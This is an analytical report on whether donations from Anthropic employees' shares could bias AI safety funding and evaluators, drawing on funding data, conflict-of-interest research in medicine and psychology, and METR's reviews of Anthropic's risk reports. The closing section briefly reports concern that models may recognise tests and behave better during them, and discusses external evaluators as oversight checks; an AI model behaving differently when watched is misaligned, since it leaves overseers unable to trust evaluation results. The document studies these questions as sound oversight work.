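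A reader added that the process begins when Anthropic hires people, since the company attracts those who already believe in its approach, and the writer accepted this. An employee's gifts may therefore match the company's interests even if neither the job nor the shares changed the employee's mind.

### How gifts could change what the field does

Donors can shift a field by supporting work they like. Transformer expected Anthropic's staff to favour safety evaluations, alignment research and practical proposals for governance. It thought they were unlikely to give much to PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work implies that companies should slow down or stop. It also expected them to avoid groups that lobby for less regulation, so their giving would exclude opponents on both sides.

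Suppose an evaluation group and a group that campaigns for a pause each start with $10 million a year. If donors increase the first budget by 50% a year and the second by 10%, after five years the evaluators have about $76 million and the campaigners about $16 million. The campaigners' share of the combined budget has fallen from half to less than a fifth, even though they have more money than before and neither group has changed its opinions. A new graduate or a legislator would still meet far more people who favor evaluations than people who favor a pause.

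Self-censorship works differently, because the recipients change their behaviour. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* imagined people not writing in favour of a pause for fear of irritating new funders. One other commenter recalled a similar worry about Sam Bankman-Fried. Even after FTX collapsed, they were reluctant to insult him in case he regained his former influence.

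Grantmakers may also avoid projects that would annoy their other clients. Suppose an adviser works for both an Anthropic engineer and a large foundation. The engineer gives $1 million to a research group that the foundation would otherwise have funded, and the foundation gives the $1 million it saved to a campaign for a pause. The engineer has indirectly paid for a campaign she may oppose. An adviser who wants to keep her as a client might never recommend the campaign to the foundation, and the campaigners would have no way of finding out why.

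This possibility has become more relevant as Coefficient Giving has taken on new clients. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that Coefficient was advising dozens of AI safety funders besides Good Ventures, some of whom could give billions. He did not say how many of these funders work at AI companies. No published case shows Coefficient withholding a recommendation for this reason.

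Friendship and shared beliefs can lead evaluators to agree with Anthropic even without gifts. An evaluator who trained with the company's researchers, reads the same forums and shares their view of AI's dangers may judge it leniently because its reasoning seems sensible to her, and she may be right. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from self-censorship, since both would produce mild reports. Other funders would help an evaluator who fears losing a grant, but one who shares the company's assumptions needs colleagues who don't.

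### One large funder and few grantmakers

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (January 2025), Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Organisations that received this funding often relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. If it ended, the other donors would have to give five times as much to replace it.

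Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists the main funders and estimates how much each gives. Manifund is itself a small funder that runs a public platform for grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
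| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's portion | 72% | 54% |

These percentages are approximate. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. Without that fund, its share would be about 67%, but its public database also leaves out some very large AI grants. A few sums appear twice because one funder gave to another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. Much of the fall to 54% is due to the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from Anthropic's main competitor. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

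Some apparent alternatives also get money from Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. He also promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which invited evaluators help donors choose projects. These funds widen the range of opinion because they use different judges, but they reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz's fortune by less than the table suggests.

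Few people investigate grants, too. In a rough estimate that took twenty minutes, a former Coefficient grantmaker calculated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world were doing this work full time in AI safety, or 70 to 90 including managers and advisers. Manifund's staffing figures add up to about 140, but they include operations and communications staff. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, so one recent recruit's opinions could decide whether several organisations exist.

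Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compared this situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He had been in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A funder can have this effect without threatening anybody. The field also tends to neglect whatever the funder overlooks. Todd reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can suffer, and organisations from the rationalist community, such as MIRI. He guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money.

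None of those exclusions was obviously meant to help Anthropic, but they show that a single foundation's preferences can leave large gaps. Coefficient Giving acknowledged the problem in October 2025, when it called for more funders to enter the field, partly to support work that Good Ventures was not well placed to fund. Transformer quoted Coefficient Giving's hope that the new funders would "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

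Having more funders makes it more likely that someone will pay for scrutiny of Anthropic, but only if the funders think differently. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of supporting a plan to investigate the company, and the plan needs only one funder. With ten funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten always reach the same decision, the chance is 10%, the same as with one funder.

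The same calculation supports an objection that Lewars discussed, known as the unilateralist's curse. If the plan were harmful and each funder had a 10% chance of missing the danger, the plan would also be much more likely to get funded with ten independent funders than with one. Lewars replied that a handful of large funders who compare notes would limit this risk, and that a lone funder has no peer to correct it. He disclosed that he runs an advisory firm and a small fund, both of which could benefit from his proposal.

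### The complaint by PauseAI US

Elmore, whose group campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, has made the most direct accusation that a funder is protecting Anthropic. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an appeal to forum users, she wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". About a year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that in 2023 Open Philanthropy had given her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause, and that she now knew it had done so "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

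In 2023, Open Philanthropy had conflicts of interest through Karnofsky's marriage and its main donors' early stake in Anthropic. But Elmore offered no document or witness showing that either influenced the decision. A funder with no connection to Anthropic could also have refused because it thought protests would fail or a pause was bad policy.

In the replies, one commenter tried to judge whether effective altruists as a whole opposed her. The evidence was mixed, since PauseAI US had ranked well in the forum's previous donation vote and many of her critical posts had been popular. The commenter added that a refusal to fund the group could mean anything from strong hostility to thinking it had narrowly missed the standard. Another thought people simply disagreed about how effective a protest movement would be, how much useful safety work companies can do, and how likely a catastrophe is.

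Elmore answered that these disagreements weren't independent of the industry. She said most of the reasons she heard for rejecting a pause amounted to fear of losing access to AI companies and standing with them. This claim is more plausible than her accusation about Open Philanthropy's motives because it doesn't assume any secret loyalty to Anthropic. It is also easier to check, since a funder's internal assessments would show whether staff counted access to companies as a reason against a grant.

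Muehlhauser gave some ordinary reasons why Coefficient may leave a good organisation short of money. The organisation may want other funders, Coefficient may have funded it recently, its next project may fall below the standard, or nobody may have had time to look at it. These reasons apply to groups whose work Coefficient already likes, so they do little to explain a decision not to explore a whole policy.

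Berger came closest to answering the accusation in September 2026, when Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said, adding that Coefficient didn't share the companies' personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He was not responding to Elmore and did not discuss why Open Philanthropy had turned down a pause.

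Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list. In October 2026 it added that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from companies their policy grants may affect. These rules cover what Coefficient and its staff own, but a grantmaker may still worry about a client who owns many shares.

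Karnofsky addressed his own conflict of interest before he joined Anthropic. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were all up to him. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares he was exposed to through his marriage. Transformer reported that he has since argued for measures that reduce risk without delaying the companies that adopt them. He could consistently hold both views if he thinks a worldwide pause would be good but one company stopping alone would achieve little. Critics suspect motivated reasoning, and it's impossible to tell from his public statements which explanation is right.

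When a commenter described PauseAI US's fundraising as a struggle, Elmore replied that it had many donors, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She thought this mixture made it healthier than charities that rely on Open Philanthropy. But the group's budget was only about $440,000 a year, and Redwood's grant alone was more than eighty times as large.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

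The support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't fit a simple theory of capture. Tallinn, its main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, yet his priorities for the fund include speed limits on AI, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. So at least one person who stood to gain from Anthropic's success has paid for work that could restrict the company. But he was already a major funder of AI safety when he invested, and he doesn't depend on Anthropic for a job or friends. An Anthropic employee may find it harder to fund such work.

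Anthropic's thousands of employees also disagree among themselves, and some may dislike the company's policies and might even fund its opponents. The forum writer accepted this but argued that capture requires only that enough staff agree to shift the overall funding. If 80% of the money went to work that suits the company, the remaining 20% would keep some critics going, but with much less funding.

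The writer assumed that colleagues, advisers and a shared interest in the share price would push donors in the same direction. Nolan describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, which partly undermines the assumption that the company and the wider field think alike. Evaluators who no longer admire the company have less social reason to judge it leniently. The split could also make donors at Anthropic more selective, so that less of their money reaches critics.

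New donors could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient, but that depends on who chooses the recipients. Suppose Anthropic's staff added $1.23 billion a year to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026. Coefficient's share of the total would fall from 54% to about 32% if the staff chose recipients themselves or used other funds, but rise to about 72% if they gave everything through Coefficient.

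In both cases, 40% of the field's money would come from the shares of one company. The Next Web wrote in September 2026 that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from "the same handful of companies". A hundred donors with separate opinions are better than one, but a rule that harmed Anthropic's business would cost all of them money.

The field has other sources of money, though less than the number of funders suggests. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to give about $100 million in 2026, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Transformer had named it as a likely beneficiary of Anthropic's staff, but its policy rules that out. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, and Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million in 2025. Manifund also mentions the Navigation Fund, which once announced $20 million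 a year for AI safety, but it seems this money never arrived.

Governments are in some ways the best alternative, because they can pay evaluators from taxes without needing a donor's approval. Several now run AI safety institutes, and American agencies fund university research on how to understand and control AI. But Berger said the government institutes had found it hard to keep staff. Public money also isn't always separate from the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million.

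The objection that people are entitled to fund what they believe in is harder to answer with figures. An employee who gives to an evaluator because she thinks its work is valuable has done nothing wrong, but the writer's definition of capture doesn't require wrongdoing. That definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe an ability that goes unused. An evaluator that praises Anthropic may have lost the freedom to criticise it, or may have found nothing serious to criticise. The writer argued that a captured community would insist it had no need to threaten its most powerful members because they have good aims, but a community whose powerful members do have good aims might say the same.

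### Predictions and the data to check them

To avoid this problem, the writer made several predictions about what would happen in the five years to March 2031 if the concern were justified. Money from Anthropic shares would exceed 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits. Organisations that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI would grow more slowly than the field as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial money from governments or from outside the industry.

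The writer would accept that they were wrong if more than half of AI safety funding came from outside the industry and organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The 40% threshold looks easy to reach. If other funding stays at its expected 2026 level, reaching the threshold would take $1.23 billion a year, as in the example above. Staff pledges and the company's matching shares were worth about $70 billion on 23 November. If donors spread this over ten years, about 18% of it would be enough, even if the founders gave nothing. The threshold would be harder to reach if other funders also gave more, as Manifund's figures suggest they are doing.

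Reaching the 40% threshold would show that the field had come to depend on Anthropic's wealth, but not that this had changed anyone's conclusions. The threshold also overlaps with the first condition for proving the writer wrong. If 40% of the funding came from Anthropic and about 8% from the OpenAI Foundation, roughly 52% would still come from outside the industry, provided that Good Ventures and the other funders in Manifund's list count as outsiders. The writer could then claim a successful prediction while critics claimed that the field's funding was diverse. Binding constraints are also an uncertain test, because a divided legislature might ignore excellent evidence against a company.

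The prediction about groups that favour binding limits is a better test of bias, because it concerns which conclusions donors reward. Researchers could classify organisations by what they had published before the new money arrived, then compare how fast groups of similar age, size and type of work grew. This matching is necessary because a campaign may grow slowly for reasons unrelated to its opinions. Private foundations, for example, cannot contribute to political campaigns. The comparison involving METR is weaker because METR already refuses some donations connected with AI companies, which might explain slow growth, and because one organisation's budget can change for many reasons.

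Manifund's Trace database, launched in August 2026, is a good place to start looking at who funds AI safety. By November it covered $3.5 billion of funding, more than 4,900 grants and over 800 funders, with dated grants going back to 2007. But some of the records are estimates, and the database itemises only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

A list of grants may also show which fund paid an organisation but not whose money it was, for example when an Anthropic employee gives through a donor-advised fund or a pooled fund. The commenter who described self-censorship suggested that organisations publish how much of their funding comes from people with a large stake in AI companies. Figures for 2026 would be especially useful, because the effect of later gifts will be hard to judge without a baseline.

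## What does research in other fields show about money and judgement?

Money can sway the judgement of honest professionals, and the best evidence comes from medicine. Studies funded by a drug's maker favour the drug more often than other studies do, and doctors prescribe more of a company's drug after its sales staff buy them meals. Laboratory experiments suggest how this can happen without anyone intending it. In AI, researchers have mostly counted financial ties to companies and have rarely tested whether those ties change anyone's findings. None of this work deals with gifts like those expected from Anthropic's staff, so it applies to them only by analogy.

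### Drug companies and trial results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published it. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

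Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, the first ratio implies that about 64% of sponsored ones would. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, since the 95% confidence intervals are 1.17 to 1.37 and 1.19 to 1.51. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed.

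The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of how carefully a study was run, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from something those checks miss. For example, a company might test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's, and the trial would still look rigorous. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up what they found.

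Part of the gap may come from how companies choose which drugs to test. A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only when it expects the drug to work, so sponsored drugs might succeed more often even if every trial were fair. Because sponsors aren't assigned to trials at random, a comparison of published studies can't fully separate the effect of this choice from bias.

Trials with mixed funding favour the sponsor somewhat less often. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials with only industry funding, and in 80% of 106 trials that also had other funding. Both figures are very high, perhaps because doctors cite successful treatments more than failures.

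### Meals and prescriptions

American drug companies gave doctors about $2 billion in payments, meals and travel in 2020, and the public can look up who received what. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues matched public records of such payments from late 2013 with the prescriptions of 279,669 physicians. Nearly all the payments were meals, and the average value was under $20.

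Physicians who had received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed more of that drug than physicians who had received none. Their odds of choosing the promoted statin, a cholesterol drug, over other statins were 1.18 times as high. For the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, the odds were 2.18 times as high. Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so that increase would correspond to a share of about 1.3%.

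These figures don't show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales staff choose which doctors to feed, and may prefer those who already like the drug or see many patients suited to it. The meals also took place from August to December, while the prescriptions covered the whole year, so a doctor could have written many of them before the first meal. DeJong and colleagues described the finding as an association.

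*No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) uses hospital gift rules to estimate the effect of the meals on prescribing. Some teaching hospitals restrict gifts to their doctors, which gives sales staff less reason to visit the area. Independent doctors nearby then receive fewer meals too, although the rules don't apply to them. The researchers compared cardiologists who were more and less exposed to this side effect in otherwise similar markets. They estimated that accepting meals from a company raised prescriptions of its statin by 34% for the average cardiologist. The estimate depends on the assumption that strict hospitals don't affect their neighbours' prescribing in some other way, but it is much better evidence of cause than a plain correlation.

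The effect of meals varied widely between doctors. Meals had no detectable effect on the least responsive tenth, and companies concentrated on the doctors they could expect to influence most. A doctor who says that lunch has never changed her prescribing may therefore be right, even if meals do influence doctors on average.

Influence did not always harm patients. Doctors prescribe statins less than guidelines recommend, and Grennan and colleagues estimated that the meals left patients better off overall, though at great expense. But for cancer drugs, *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) found that doctors prescribed 4% more of a company's drug in the year after a payment. The increase began in the month they received the payment, and patients' survival did not improve. *The Cost of Influence* estimates that each dollar doctors received led to $30 in extra spending on drugs.

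A laboratory experiment shows the same impulse where neither sales talk nor medical information could explain it. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) asked students to choose between two products on behalf of a client, another student. Some first received a small gift from one of the sellers. The American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), a summary of the published version, which had 740 participants, reports that recipients tended to favour the giver at the client's expense. They did so even though the gift had no conditions and they knew what it was for.

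A gift three times as large had less effect, perhaps because it felt more like a bribe. But DeJong and colleagues found that among doctors, more expensive meals were associated with more prescribing. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a grant of several million dollars affects a charity. In the gift experiment, people also reacted strongly against a seller who could have given them something and didn't, so disappointed applicants may be biased as well.

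### How taking a side changes the evidence

Having a stake in the answer can also bias a person who has received nothing. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a series of experiments about a lawsuit. Students read the same account of a real road accident, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the motorcyclist and the other to play the driver. Before trying to settle, each student privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair.

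The students who played the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those who played the driver. Both groups had the same documents and would have earned more by guessing accurately, so they were apparently misleading themselves. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle.

When students learned their side before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. The first group had evidently given more weight to facts that helped their side as they read. In a later version, the experimenters asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining, and the failure rate fell from 35% to 4%.

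Experienced negotiators behave similarly. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania named comparable districts for salary talks, each side tended to choose districts that suited its case. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that in simulated wage talks, the size of the two sides' biases strongly predicted how long strikes lasted.

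Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a different experiment on self-serving belief with a larger sample, but found that people's beliefs leaned, if anything, against their own interest. People don't slant every belief in their own favour, and the effect is probably easiest to produce when they have a lot of ambiguous material to select from.

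The evidence about whether Anthropic makes the world safer is similarly plentiful and ambiguous. Someone who joined the company, received shares and then studied the question is like the student who learned her side first. Carlsmith, who published his doubts before he joined, is closer to the student who read the documents before taking a side, although he already had friends at the company and knew about the job.

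### When disclosure helps

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, but the best-known experiment on disclosure found that this can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars they saw briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of their estimators about this conflict of interest.

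| Adviser's situation | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, so they went about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the estimates were still higher than they would have been without disclosure. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt that exaggeration was fair once the estimators had been warned.

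Unlike the estimators, real readers can often consult a second adviser and check an adviser's reputation, and later studies found conditions in which disclosure does more good. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a payment that would give them a conflict of interest. More advisers turned it down when they would have to disclose it, so their advice was less biased. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private.

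Neither disclosure nor limits on gift size weakened the influence of gifts on the students in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment. Disclosure may still help readers of a conflicted expert's work. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues showed economists and members of the American public summaries of good research and then revealed a conflict of interest. Trust in the findings fell by about 30% on average. It fell by about half when a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, and rose by about 12% when the company had explicitly given up that right.

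The survey measured trust, not accuracy, so the 30% discount may be too large or too small. It also found that financial economists discounted the work of conflicted colleagues in their own field less than that of conflicted economists who studied competition between firms, while specialists in competition did the reverse. AI safety researchers may well be similarly generous to one another. Only 2% of the economists surveyed thought their peers disclosed conflicts adequately.

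### Whether wealth itself makes people less ethical

Some of the worry about Anthropic's staff concerns what wealth does to character, and the evidence on this is much weaker. In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies that linked higher social class with unethical behaviour. Observers at road junctions in California recorded that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles and pedestrians waiting to cross. In a laboratory study, people prompted to feel rich took about twice as many sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children.

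Another psychologist, Gregory Francis, soon objected that studies of this size should sometimes fail even when the effect is real, so seven successes out of seven suggested that unfavourable results were missing. Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated both traffic studies and did not find the pattern. In a Dutch field experiment by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), rich households were more likely than poor ones to return misdelivered envelopes of money, apparently because they were under less financial pressure.

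Piff's studies are weak support for the fear that wealth will corrupt Anthropic's employees, but the failed replications aren't very reassuring either. The lawsuit experiment suggests that a rich person may be honest with a stranger's envelope and still misjudge the company her fortune depends on. None of these studies followed people who had suddenly become rich.

### Company money in technology research

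*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes the best-known comparison between AI and an industry that corrupted science, in this case tobacco. Tobacco companies set up a research council in 1954 that eventually spent more than $130 million and supported about 2,600 papers. Much of the work was sound, but most of it did not concern the effects of smoking, and some looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. The companies could cite the council as proof that they were acting responsibly, while it drew attention away from their product.

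Abdalla and Abdalla examined the computer science faculties of four leading universities to see whether technology companies had a similar reach. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could trace, 52% had received money from a large technology company. The share was 58% (19 of 33) among those who had published on the ethics of AI, and also 58% among all the professors who worked on AI. The companies were funding AI research in general, with no sign of a special effort to reach its critics.

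Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge limits to the comparison. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, and no similar archive exists for AI. They also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They counted financial ties but didn't check whether professors with ties reached different conclusions from those without.

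Later studies have counted such ties on a larger scale. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found at least one industry author on 27.65% of papers about language processing, and on more than a third of those from 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with company funding became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or charitable funding. Company funding may bring papers more attention, or companies may be good at choosing strong researchers who need expensive computers.

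Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, came closer to the question of bias by comparing research topics. They classified 1,178 safety and reliability papers from six universities and five companies, including Anthropic. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with risks that arise once people use the models, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion. But the figure for universities was only 6%, so working for a company can't explain most of the neglect.

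The most thorough study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals for recent funding, employment or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, fewer than half of which disclosed them. Only 21% of the authors had ties, but a few well-connected scientists appeared on many of the papers. Of the academics who edited the papers for the journals, 34% also had ties.

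Papers with company ties were unusually common in work on why people share false news and unusually rare in work on how the platforms operate. A company would presumably prefer the first subject, because it places responsibility on users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues said they could not prove that the money had caused this pattern. Experiments on sharing false headlines may also be easier to run with a company's help.

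### What carries over to AI safety

A drug company that sponsors a trial usually picks the question and owns the product, and it can see the results before anyone else. An Anthropic employee who gives to an evaluator through a pooled fund does none of this. The evaluator may never learn her name, in which case its staff should feel less urge to return the favour. She does have a financial interest in the evaluator's findings, but it is modest relative to her holdings. If she kept $10 million in shares and a critical report lowered the price by 1%, she would lose $100,000.

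The gifts are more like sponsorship in two ways. Because of Anthropic's match, most of the money in a typical gift may come from the company. An evaluator can also know that much of its budget comes from Anthropic's staff without knowing any individual donor. But the doctors' meals came from a sales force that chose its targets, and nobody has reported anything comparable at Anthropic, so the 34% rise in prescribing can't be used to estimate the size of any effect on evaluators.

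Many of the likely donors held the movement's views about AI before they had money. If they fund work they already agree with, the result could be what Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call "industrial selection". The funded scientists publish more, win promotion and train students, while equally sincere colleagues with other approaches fall behind. This fits gifts from Anthropic's staff better than the experiments on favours do, because it can happen even if recipients feel no debt and donors don't intend to influence anyone.

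The tobacco comparison fits less well. Tobacco companies paid to create doubt about whether their product was dangerous, whereas many people at Anthropic say theirs could be catastrophic and would happily fund research to prove it. Any bias is more likely to affect views on what to do about the danger, such as whether a careful company should keep building more powerful models. Studies that only test whether research plays down a product's harms would miss this bias.

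Bias of either kind would be difficult to measure in AI safety. Medical researchers could detect a risk ratio of 1.27 because they had thousands of trials with clear results, and patients' deaths to compare them with. If half of independent evaluations of AI companies were favourable, and gifts had the same effect as drug sponsorship, researchers would need about 210 independent evaluations and 210 by recipients of gifts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few evaluations are similar enough to compare, and there is no record of real catastrophes to show which were right.

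*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on bodies that would check AI companies' claims, calls for research into when and how evaluators can be swayed. An experiment like the one about the lawsuit would be more practical than waiting for hundreds of real evaluations. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the same safety report, tell a random half that the company's staff were major donors to their organisation, and compare the verdicts.

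## Has the community gone easier on Anthropic so far?

Effective altruists and the AI safety researchers close to them have kept criticizing Anthropic. As the listing approached in the autumn of 2026, several of them did so more harshly than before, and one researcher gave up his shares when he resigned in protest. This counts against the simplest form of the fear, that people will stop criticizing the company as the money comes closer. But many of the most vocal critics stood to gain little from Anthropic's donors anyway. Nobody can count the criticism that people chose not to write, and there seems to be no survey of how members' trust in the company has changed.

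### METR's reviews

METR is the most useful test case, because its staff are close to Anthropic's and it publishes its opinions of the company's safety claims. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but thought several steps in the argument were weak. Its main worry was that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which would make good results weaker evidence. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. It acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public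 had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Two months later, METR was blunter. Anthropic had argued in another report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

The October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling misalignment out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or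 cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

METR published its most damaging finding on 5 November, after a much closer look. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that most of the speedup came from AI helping with the research.

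In August, Anthropic had given the public a milder account, writing that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Like Daniela Amodei's remark that she was not the expert on effective altruism, the public wording was literally true but left readers with an incomplete picture.

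The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and used to work at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall pace rather than what it had observed in current models.

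These reviews make it hard to argue that friendship has silenced METR, but they don't settle whether METR can hold Anthropic to account. In September, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not. Dario Amodei had just promised to give outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" to the company, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges answered that METR had too few staff, had no powers that Anthropic could not take away, and was not independent enough. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

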